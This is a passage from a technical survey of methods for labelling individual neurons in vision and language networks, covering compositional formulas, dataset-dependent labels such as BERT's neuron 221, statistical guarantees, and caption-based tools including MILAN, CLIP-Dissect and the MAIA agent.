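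Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination and that 40 (31 per cent) were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

- 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as words for towers or for bathrooms.
- 28 responded to something a person can see in the images but would not guess from the words. The formula for one unit is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images have vertical rails in common, and Broden has no concept for vertical rails.
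- 10 responded to a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water or rivers that are not blue.

For the vertical-rails unit, Network Dissection would have named one of the three objects. The formula includes all three, which is enough for a person looking at the images to work out the theme, but the theme is not in the label.

### Neurons in a sentence-inference model

Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a language model for natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained the model on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has 570,000 sentence pairs, and examined the 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer. The probing dataset was 10,000 held-out pairs.

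The concepts here were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, each counted separately for premise and hypothesis, plus four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. A neuron counted as active when its activation was above zero, and the analysis left out neurons that were active on fewer than 500 pairs.

Many of the formulas were crude rules. One neuron was active when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and it made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". Another responded to "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" in the hypothesis. A third responded when the two sentences shared most of their words, and made the answer "implied" more likely. Earlier work had shown that models for this task rely on such shortcuts, and Mu and Andreas located them in single neurons. Models learn the shortcuts because the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to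 use certain words for certain answers.

They then tested whether neurons with better-fitting formulas go with better predictions. For each neuron, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. Accuracy rose with the neuron's IoU in the scene classifier (r = 0.31) but fell in the sentence model (r = −0.60). Their explanation is that scene concepts such as "bed" are relevant to recognising scenes, while a short rule about words is too simple to justify an inference, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably a shortcut. The negative correlation was strongest for short formulas, which fits this account.

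The explanation is plausible, but IoU is an awkward measure of how well a label explains a neuron in this model. A label that covers every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so a neuron that is often active can score well with an uninformative label. The illustrated neuron with the highest IoU, 0.586, is one that Mu and Andreas mark as "unclear". Its formula requires little more than a noun in the premise and the absence of a few words from the hypothesis. They report no control for how often each neuron is active, so differences in activity could account for part of the −0.60.

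### Copy-paste tests

If a formula describes a neuron correctly, a person should be able to use it to change the model's output. Both networks were suited to this test because the neurons studied feed directly into the final layer, and the weight between a neuron and a class shows which answer the neuron supports. Mu and Andreas picked neurons whose formulas looked like mistakes and edited inputs by hand to exploit them.

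One neuron that supports the class "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same scenes made the same error. Another neuron supports "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". That edit did not work across the other networks, so it probably exploits a quirk of this network.

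In the sentence model, one neuron links "nobody" in the hypothesis to contradiction. In one example, the premise describes three women preparing a meal, and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" follows from it. Changing the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" changes the correct answer to "neither", but the model answered "contradiction".

This is stronger evidence than a matching score, because the formula predicts what happens on inputs outside the probing dataset. But Mu and Andreas chose the examples and give no success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted objects, pasting the igloo worked quite reliably, while pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" worked less often. They also warn against treating the formulas as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

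### When a long OR describes an abstraction

The search adds whatever raises the IoU, whether or not the concepts are related. It can return "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field", which reads like a description of planted fields, or "fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit", which reads like a list of three unrelated things.

A formula's IoU is easy to raise. If the formula's mask and the unit's mask overlap in I pixels and their union is U pixels, then IoU = I/U. Joining another concept with OR adds i new pixels inside the unit's mask and e new pixels outside it. The new score is (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher than the old one whenever i/e is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.10, the score rises if more than about 9 per cent of the added area lies inside the unit's mask. That is well above chance, since the mask covers only 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so the unit does respond to the new concept to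 some degree. But the new concept can raise the score even if it is unrelated to the others.

The unselected examples in the appendix of Mu and Andreas show that the size of the gain does not settle the matter either.

| Unit | Formula at length 3 | IoU at lengths 1, 3 and 10 | Reading by Mu and Andreas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057, 0.127, 0.133 | fields of plants |
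| 29 | house OR porch OR town house | 0.088, 0.092, 0.093 | house fronts |
| 16 | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.031, 0.064, 0.112 | polysemantic |
| 24 | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.053, 0.058, 0.060 | polysemantic |

Unit 16 is polysemantic and gains the most of the four from longer formulas. At length three, its formula looks like a neat abstraction, "indoor sports halls". Later additions are windmills, hangars and fire escapes, and the score nearly doubles.

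Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, argued that IoU is the wrong measure here, because the search maximises it and longer formulas therefore score higher by design. They proposed detection accuracy, which is precision counted by image. It takes the images that contain what the label describes and measures the share in which the unit is active on it. Three-concept formulas had higher IoU than single concepts for almost every unit in four networks. But the single concept had higher detection accuracy for 54 to 56 per cent of units in three of the networks and for 38 per cent in AlexNet.

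Precision has the opposite bias, however, and favours narrow labels, such as "dog" for the pet unit. When Makinwa and colleagues chose formulas by detection accuracy, 438 of 512 units ended up with a single concept, and they advise against choosing formulas this way. The effect of formulas on precision also depends on whether it is measured by image or by pixel. In the figures from La Rosa and colleagues, replacing single concepts with formulas lowers precision by image from 0.58 to 0.53 but raises precision by pixel from 0.15 to 0.18.

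Another approach is to include the abstractions in the vocabulary. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, labelled whole images with 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They score a formula by its AUC, the probability that the unit is more active on a random image that fits the formula than on a random one that does not. This requires no outlines or threshold. A researcher can also require the formula to cover a minimum share of the images. Raising that minimum gradually broadens the label for one ResNet-18 neuron.

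| Formula | Images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The table puts a price on abstraction: each broader label fits worse, and the researcher has to decide how much fit to give up. Bykov and colleagues also checked their method where the right answer is known, on the output neurons of classifiers, each of which stands for one class. It named the correct class for 73 to 87 per cent of neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, against about 19 per cent for Network Dissection. (The comparison is hard on Network Dissection, which expects a grid of activations, and these neurons produce a single number.)

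They also test whether activations on images that fit the label differ significantly from those on other images. This removes bad guesses, but it is a weak check on a label that a search has already picked as the best. At the usual 5 per cent level, a unit with random activations would pass the test for about 74 of the 1,473 candidate labels.

A more direct test is whether the abstraction predicts something the formula does not list. "Sports fields" predicts that unit 106 will respond to football fields, but the formula excludes them. So the short summary is less accurate than the list, at least for the strongest activations.

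### Labels for weaker activations

All of these masks come from the top 0.5 per cent of activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest by sorting each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, and searching for a separate three-concept formula for each range. The original search, at about an hour per unit, would have been too slow for this. They cut the time to under two minutes by using the sizes and positions of the masks to estimate which formulas could not score highest, and skipping those.

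To see whether the weaker activations matter, they also blocked one range of activations at a time and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed. Blocking the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent of predictions.

| Range | Mean IoU | Units with a default label | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
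| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The best scores are in the range where the labels are least meaningful. Most labels there are unions of colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks and found labels of this kind in every range. They call them default labels, which the search returns when activations have no particular pattern. A label with an IoU of 0.27 can therefore be meaningless, while one with an IoU of 0.09 in the strongest range may reflect a real match. This simple control shows that IoU values from different ranges are not comparable.

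In the ranges above that, labels often became more specific as activations grew. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another had the unrelated labels windmill, closet and amusement park in different ranges. Of 128 units inspected by hand, about 85 per cent were polysemantic across the full range, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas found when looking only at the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a unit as polysemantic unless its labels for all five ranges are related, and they call this judgement subjective. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many units seem to have a coherent meaning only because earlier methods examined the strongest activations.

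The last column of the table supports this concern. Blocking any of the middle ranges changed about as many predictions as blocking the top 0.5 per cent. The middle ranges probably cover many more positions, so each position may matter less. Still, a label that describes only the top range leaves out activity that the network uses.

### Guaranteed optimal formulas

Beam search can discard a concept early even when it is part of the best formula. Nobody knew how often this happened until La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula of a given length.

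For each partial formula, their algorithm computes upper and lower limits on the IoU the formula could reach with more concepts added. If one formula's upper limit is below another's lower limit, no extension of the first can have the highest IoU, so the algorithm drops it. It explores the most promising formulas first and tightens the limits as it searches. For three-concept formulas on Broden, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly the same as the original beam search.

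Beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9 per cent of units in a ResNet-18, 23 per cent in an AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet-161. Excluding cases in which both formulas have the same IoU and differ only in how they connect the concepts, the shares are about 7, 23 and 28 per cent. Where the formulas differed, optimal search raised mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in the AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet.

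Formulas with equal IoU can still imply different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. This could not be checked because the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not exclude them.

Even the best possible three-concept formula overlaps only slightly with the typical unit, so the weak scores of compositional labels are mostly not caused by the search. The remaining possible causes are the vocabulary, the threshold and the units themselves.

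### Masks for any concept a user can name

The vocabulary is the easiest of these to change. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced human outlines with masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model, a network that takes any list of words and marks where the things they name appear in an image. Researchers can therefore choose their own list of concepts, and the search for formulas runs as before.

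On scene photographs that people had already annotated, the mean IoU for the strongest range was 0.079 with the segmentation model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. The higher score does not show that the new labels are better, because each score uses its own masks and the model makes mistakes, such as marking tall tanks as arcade machines. In the strongest range, the two approaches agreed on only 56 per cent of the concepts in their labels. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others arose because neither vocabulary had a word for what the images shared.

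The open-vocabulary method's advantage is clearer where no suitable annotations exist. For a network that classifies bird species, the older method had to use annotated photographs of scenes, and it matched one unit to "pool table" with an IoU of 0.33. The open-vocabulary method could use bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts. Participants in a 100-person study rated its labels 4.3 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared with 1.5 for the labels from scene photographs.

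A researcher can also add a missing concept and run the search again. One unit in the scene classifier had a label made of near-synonyms, including "trade name" and "brand name". Its images suggested shop windows, which the dataset had no concept for. After the researchers added the missing concepts, the search selected them and the IoU rose. The search would have left them out if they had matched the unit less well than the old ones, so a bad suggestion does little harm. But someone still has to look at the images and think of the right concept, and the segmentation model has to be able to mark it in the images. La Rosa and Gilpin say the model often can't do this for visual patterns, such as the one in the vertical-rails unit.

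## Text models and labels that change with the dataset, 2019 to 2021

Network Dissection needs images in which people have outlined the objects, but text already comes divided into words and phrases that can serve as labels. Before Mu and Andreas wrote formulas for a sentence-inference model, two groups had found ways to connect words with single units.

### From sentences to units and back

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, labelled units in convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. Some of the networks classified reviews and news, and others translated. The method has four steps for each unit.

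1. Average the unit's activation over each training sentence and take the ten sentences with the highest averages.
2. Split these sentences into phrases, words and morphemes (meaningful parts of words, such as the plural "s"). These are the candidate labels.
3. Repeat each candidate until it is as long as an average training sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball", and run the result through the network.
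4. Keep the three candidates that activate the unit most.

The repetition allows a fair comparison between long and short candidates. A score that compared a candidate's frequency in the top sentences with its frequency in the whole corpus had favoured long phrases simply because they are rare.

The method gave one unit the labels "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another the labels "what", "who" and "where". It works poorly for concepts more abstract than a phrase. One unit's top sentences shared a tone, and its labels included "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place", which reflect the tone but don't name it. On average, units were more active on training sentences that contained one of their labels than on random ones, so the labels also apply to sentences outside the top ten.

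Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, started from a linguistic property and looked for the neurons associated with it. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of all the neurons in a translation or language model. They ranked neurons by the size of their weights, whether positive or negative. The ten words that most activated one neuron in an English–French translation model were the names of nine months and "presidential". Another neuron responded to "no", "not", "nothing" and similar words.

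To test the ranking, they set most of the neurons to zero. The classifier identified English parts of speech in the translation model with 93.5 per cent accuracy using all neurons, 69.8 per cent using only the top tenth of the ranking, and 15.8 per cent using only the bottom tenth. But when they trained a new classifier on each group, accuracy was 89.1 per cent for the top tenth and 80.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Low-ranked neurons therefore contain much of the same information, and a high rank shows only that one classifier relied on the neuron.

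Both groups ran their networks on the same kind of text they had used for training. The translation model with the month neuron, for example, was trained on United Nations documents. A label found this way might not hold in novels or search queries.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a label that fits a neuron in one corpus can fail in another. BERT is a language model that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Neuron 221, one of the numbers in its final layer, seemed easy to label because the sentences that activated it most in one corpus looked like song titles. In a second corpus, the sentences that activated it most described historical events with dates, and in a third they had a different theme.

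To find out how common this was, the researchers computed final-layer vectors for 624,712 sentences from four corpora. They showed annotators small sets of sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Each set contained either the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, or, as a control, sentences picked at random. The annotators did not know which kind of set they were seeing.

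| How the sentences were chosen | Number examined | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 neurons | 80% |
| Highest score along a random direction | 33 directions | 82% |
| At random | 29 sets | 14% |

The patterns are mostly real, since annotators rarely saw one in the random sentences. But they changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. A researcher who used only one corpus would have found one of these patterns and had no reason to doubt it.

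Random directions in BERT did as well as neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same for images in 2013, and the BERT study added blind annotators and a control. The rotation test in vision had favoured single neurons, but the two results need not conflict, because that test scored each unit on a whole dataset, while the BERT annotators saw only the sentences with the highest activations. BERT's final layer also lacks the ReLU that seems to align concepts with single units in image networks.

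### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes:

- Each corpus covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and different corpora occupy different parts of BERT's space of vectors.
- Sentences with nearby vectors tend to have similar meanings, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction resemble one another.
- Annotators sometimes see a pattern that is not there. The 14 per cent for random sentences suggests that this happens too seldom to explain the result.

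A hypothetical map illustrates how the first two causes combine. Each sentence is a point, and the neuron is more active for sentences further east. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Sentences from an encyclopedia fill a region in the north, and sentences from news reports fill one in the south. The easternmost encyclopedia sentences happen to contain song titles, while the easternmost news sentences are about anniversaries of battles.

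A researcher who looks at the encyclopedia sentences that activate a neuron most strongly will label it "song titles", while one who looks at news sentences will label the same neuron "battles". Each label fits every sentence that researcher looked at. If the researchers instead take the sentences furthest along a random direction in the model's activation space, they will find other clusters that look just as coherent.

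The study distinguishes three kinds of concept that a direction can follow. On the map, they look like this:

- A global concept increases towards the east everywhere. For example, sentences might become more formal towards the east in both regions.
- A dataset-level concept does so in one corpus only. Encyclopedia sentences might be more and more about music towards the east, while the news reports show no such trend.
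- A local concept holds only in one small area. The song titles sit at the tip, and the sentences just west of them have nothing to do with music.

A list of top-activating sentences can look the same for a local, dataset-level or global concept. A researcher has to look at weaker activations in the same corpus to tell a local concept from a dataset-level one, and needs a second corpus to tell a dataset-level concept from a global one.

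### How far the finding reaches

The study covers a few dozen neurons and directions in the final layer of one model, with one vector per sentence. The researchers checked layers 2 and 7 only informally. They also didn't show that neuron 221 has no global meaning, since song titles and dated events may share some property that nobody noticed. "Song titles" may be a good label for someone who will only use the model on that corpus, but it is a mistake to treat it as a description of the neuron in general.

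*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting labels to "subtle polysemanticity". The neuron has several themes, but this is hard to notice because each corpus reveals only one.

The obvious remedy is a more varied probing dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its labels may avoid the illusion. The neurons it studies each promote one particular next token and probably behave consistently across contexts. Its texts also come from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples draws on at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. A single ranked list from the mixture would then hide the neuron's other themes as thoroughly as a narrow corpus does. Ranking each corpus separately, as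 the BERT study did, avoids this. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest confirming labels on several datasets.

Two studies show that the problem persists in recent language models, but they disagree about its extent. Both concern "hallucination neurons", whose activations help a classifier predict whether a model's answer is made up. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested such classifiers on five models. Their average AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. Classifiers trained on computer code scored 0.507 in other domains.

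*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used three question-answering datasets and the model Gemma 3 4B. No neuron was selected for all three datasets, yet classifiers trained on one dataset still worked on the others. The domains may explain the difference, since sets of factual questions have more in common than code and law do. Even in this more favourable study, the signal that carried over was spread across many neurons, and which ones were labelled "hallucination neurons" still depended on the dataset.

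### Pool tables and horses

Labels in image models also change with the probing dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on one ResNet-18 scene classifier, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), as separate probing datasets. 123 neurons passed the IoU cutoff of 0.04 on both datasets. In their full list, 69 of these, or 56 per cent, have very different labels (the main text of the paper gives 60).

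| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 172 | car | 0.055 | bus | 0.101 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

Only neuron 9 counts as consistent here, although "car" and "bus" are hardly far apart.

The datasets differ in their images as well as their vocabulary. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

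Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the neurons' labels differed between the datasets because the neurons were polysemantic. They scored each neuron for both of its labels on both datasets. Only seven of the 69 neurons passed the cutoff for both concepts, so they concluded that polysemanticity was not the cause.

This check can miss concepts that a neuron responds to. Every neuron with the Pascal label "bus" in the list of 69 scores exactly zero for "bus" on ADE20k, probably because ADE20k uses the word "autobus". Rare concepts also have little chance of passing. If a dog fills 4 per cent of a picture, dogs cover about 0.02 per cent of all pixels in ADE20k. A mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels can then reach an IoU of at most 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, even if it includes every dog. So some of the 69 neurons may well respond to both concepts, but a researcher using one dataset would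 have found only one of the two labels.

They advise choosing probing data that resembles the training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the classifier's last layer on each probing dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7 per cent of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal, so ADE20k is the better choice for this network. The advice works less well if people will use the network on other kinds of images, because the labels may not hold for those images.

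### Guarantees for labels from a finite sample

A label can also be wrong because the probing dataset is too small, even if it contains the right kind of data. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how large this error can be. They treat labelling as the reverse of machine learning, because it searches for a human concept that matches a unit rather than a network that matches human concepts. Standard results about learning from samples therefore apply to labelling too.

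Suppose a method has a fixed list of |C| candidate labels and n inputs drawn independently from some population. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label and the unit agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's accuracy on the sample is within r of its accuracy in the population, where

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n ).

The method might overrate the label it chooses by up to r and underrate the best label by up to r, so the chosen label is at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the difference is at most 0.046.

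Accuracy is a poor score for labels, however. If a unit is active on 5 per cent of inputs, a label that covers nothing is 95 per cent accurate. For more useful scores, fewer inputs count towards n:

- For IoU, only inputs where the unit is active or the label applies count.
- For recall (the share of active inputs that the label covers), only inputs where the unit is active count. For precision, only inputs that the label covers count. Yan and colleagues treat the unit as the detector, so they call the first score precision and the second recall.
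- For AUC, n is multiplied by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs that the label covers.

If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, r for AUC in the example above rises to 0.73, which is too large to guarantee anything. IoU also needs many images. To guarantee picking the best label when its IoU is 0.02 higher than the next best, r must be at most 0.01. That takes about 54,000 images in which the unit is active or the concept is present, and Broden has only 63,305 images in all. (Network Dissection counts pixels, but pixels in the same image are not independent.) These are worst-case limits, and a method will often find the best label with far less data. But many of the labels in the earlier sections were chosen on IoU differences as small as 0.02.

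Yan and colleagues also propose a way to measure how stable a label is. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method again. After 100 runs, they collect the labels in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent, until the collected labels account for at least 95 of the runs. This gives a short list of possible labels instead of a single one.

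The stability of Network Dissection's labels varied greatly between image networks. The most frequent label appeared in an average of 79 per cent of runs for a ResNet-50, 91 per cent for a vision transformer and 28 per cent for a ConvNeXt.

They prove a lower limit on the probability that the list contains the right label, if that label is among the candidates and beats all the others by a fixed margin. The proof treats the runs as independent, but they all reuse one dataset, so the true probability may be below this limit.

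Neither guarantee protects against the illusion in BERT. Both hold only if the sample comes from the population the label is meant to describe, and a new corpus is a different population. If a researcher resampled the corpus in which neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles, they would probably get the label "song titles" almost every time.

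## Written descriptions of vision neurons, from 2022

Network Dissection and the formula searches depend on a list of concepts, so they could not name the theme of the vertical-rails unit. In 2022 researchers got around short lists by training a network to write captions for units and by matching units against 20,000 English words. Both approaches label a unit from the images that activate it most. From 2024 on, researchers generated new images to look for errors that the top images cannot reveal.

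### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) treats labelling as a kind of captioning. Its method, MILAN, takes parts of several images and writes one caption for what they have in common. The method has five steps.

1. Find the 15 images that activate the unit most.
2. Mark the regions of those images where the activation is above the unit's 99th percentile. Call this set of regions E.
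3. Use a captioning model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person who saw these regions would write the description d. Beam search over this model produces 50 likely descriptions.
4. Use a small language model, which never receives the images, to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit.
5. Score each of the 50 descriptions by log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d), and keep the best.

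The score is a weighted form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable a description becomes once the images are known. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so step 5 ranks descriptions by p(d | E) / p(d)^0.2. The example below uses invented probabilities for a unit that responds to splashing water.

| Description | Probability given the images | Probability for any unit | Score with full division | Score with weight 0.2 |
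|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar colours | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.050 |
| splashes of water | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.063 |
| splashes water foam | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 500 | 0.008 |

The captioning model alone would rank "similar colours" first, because people write that about all sorts of units. Dividing by p(d) corrects for this and puts "splashes of water" ahead. But full division also penalises common words such as "the" and "of", which favours phrases that are rare only because they are clumsy. With a weight of 0.2, a description that is 100 times rarer gains only a factor of 2.5, so it must still be a likely description of the images.

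To train both models, Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks, including classifiers and image generators. Three people described each unit's 15 images, which gave 60,000 descriptions.

"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" then tested MILAN on networks whose human-written descriptions were left out of its training data. The paper compared MILAN's labels with those descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing vectors for their words.

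| Network and training images | Formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Hernandez and colleagues explain that formulas score worse than single words partly because their version of Network Dissection used several segmentation models with a large vocabulary, while the formula search used a fixed dataset with a smaller one. The formulas were also often complicated, which made them less precise. The measure probably adds to the gap, because a string of ANDs and ORs does not read like something a person would write, even when it describes the unit well.

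People wrote the human descriptions from the same kind of top images, so agreement with them is little evidence about the rest of a unit's activity. Hernandez and colleagues call this test a sanity check, not direct evidence that the labels are reliable.

Some labels fail even on the top images. For a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN left out the cupcakes. It called brass instruments "noodle dishes" and described a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns". For a unit active on crowds, it wrote "athletes", which describes what surrounds the marked regions. In an example from *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024), a person listed the tops of buildings, windows, part of a pizza and several other things, while MILAN wrote "Roofs and roofs".

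### Searching and editing a network by its labels

Written labels let a researcher search a network by keyword. Hernandez and colleagues used this to audit 12 classifiers trained on photographs in which faces had been blurred to protect privacy. They searched for labels containing "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth" and inspected the matching units by hand. They found 142 units that respond to faces, a third fewer than the 213 in networks of the same designs trained on unblurred photographs. Several units in the blurred networks responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

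The researchers also used MILAN's labels to repair a classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten object classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent on test images with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9 per cent on images without text. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points. Removing units in the same order of importance, but without regard to their labels, raised it by less than one point.

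This comparison is good evidence that the text labels are useful, but the researchers used the misleading images to decide how many units to remove. When they chose the number without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without using outlined objects or human descriptions of units. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns images into vectors and the other turns text into vectors, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar.

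1. CLIP measures the similarity between every probing image and every word on a list.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program averages each unit's activations over all positions in an image.
3. For each unit, the program picks the word that best fits its top 100 images, relative to how well the word fits the top images of other units in the layer.

Like MILAN, step 3 uses mutual information, but it doesn't require training a captioning model. CLIP's similarities give a probability p(t | x) that the word t describes image x. Each of the 100 images contributes a factor of 1 − m + m × p(t | x), where the weight m falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. The program multiplies these factors and divides the result by the average product for all units in the layer. An image that doesn't fit the word at all contributes a factor between 0.002 and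 0.03, not zero, so one poorly matching image doesn't rule out the word.

CLIP-Dissect needs no annotations for its probing images, and it labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with almost an hour for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. It can also name things that are missing from the probing images. When the images included no birds, it named the right species for 22 of 59 bird units in a classifier's output layer. Network Dissection could not do this, because the IoU for an absent concept is zero.

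The word list still limits the labels. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct label is the class name. They used vectors from a language model to measure how similar each label was to the class name.

| Word list | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
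| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet's class names | 0.97 |

CLIP-Dissect named 95 per cent of the output units exactly when its list of possible labels was the class names, but nobody has such a list for a hidden layer. A list of single words also rules out labels such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which MILAN produced for one unit. Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may not work on networks for specialised material, such as astronomical images, because CLIP may handle such material poorly.

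They also tried comparing words with activations over all the images, using cosine similarity. This named only 16 per cent of the output units correctly, perhaps because it gave too much weight to images that barely activate a unit. However, output units are an easy case for a method that uses only top-activating images, because each is trained to detect one class, while many hidden units are polysemantic.

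### MAIA and experiments on a unit

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect don't check their labels on new images, so, like the crowd workers of 2014, they can fail to catch a label that is too broad. If a unit labelled "cars" responds only to red sports cars, testing it on a picture of a blue van would show that the label is wrong.

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built a system called MAIA to run such tests. It uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts both text and images, to write short programs that call on four main tools:

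- a search for the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the unit most;
- an image generator that follows a written prompt;
- an image editor that follows written instructions;
- a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of earlier hypotheses, that describes what a set of images has in common.

MAIA usually starts with the top images and lists several hypotheses. It then runs an experiment, revises the list and repeats this until it settles on a label. For a unit that seems to respond to bow ties, it can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or edit a picture to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. If the activation falls after the edit, the bow tie was probably the cause.

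The researchers measured how well the labels predict a unit's activations on new images. For each unit, GPT-4 turned the labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts into 42 prompts, half for images that should activate the unit and half for unrelated images. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that fit each label best and the seven that fit it least, and an image generator made images from the chosen prompts.

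Pooling the prompts can reveal that a label omits a theme. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, a prompt about dogs may be treated as unrelated and still activate the unit. This works only if another method's label mentions dogs.

The table shows the average activation on images that fit the label minus the average on unrelated images. Experts used the same tools as MAIA to label a quarter of the units.

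| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, a classifier | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 1.35 | 0.64 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| CLIP's image network | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

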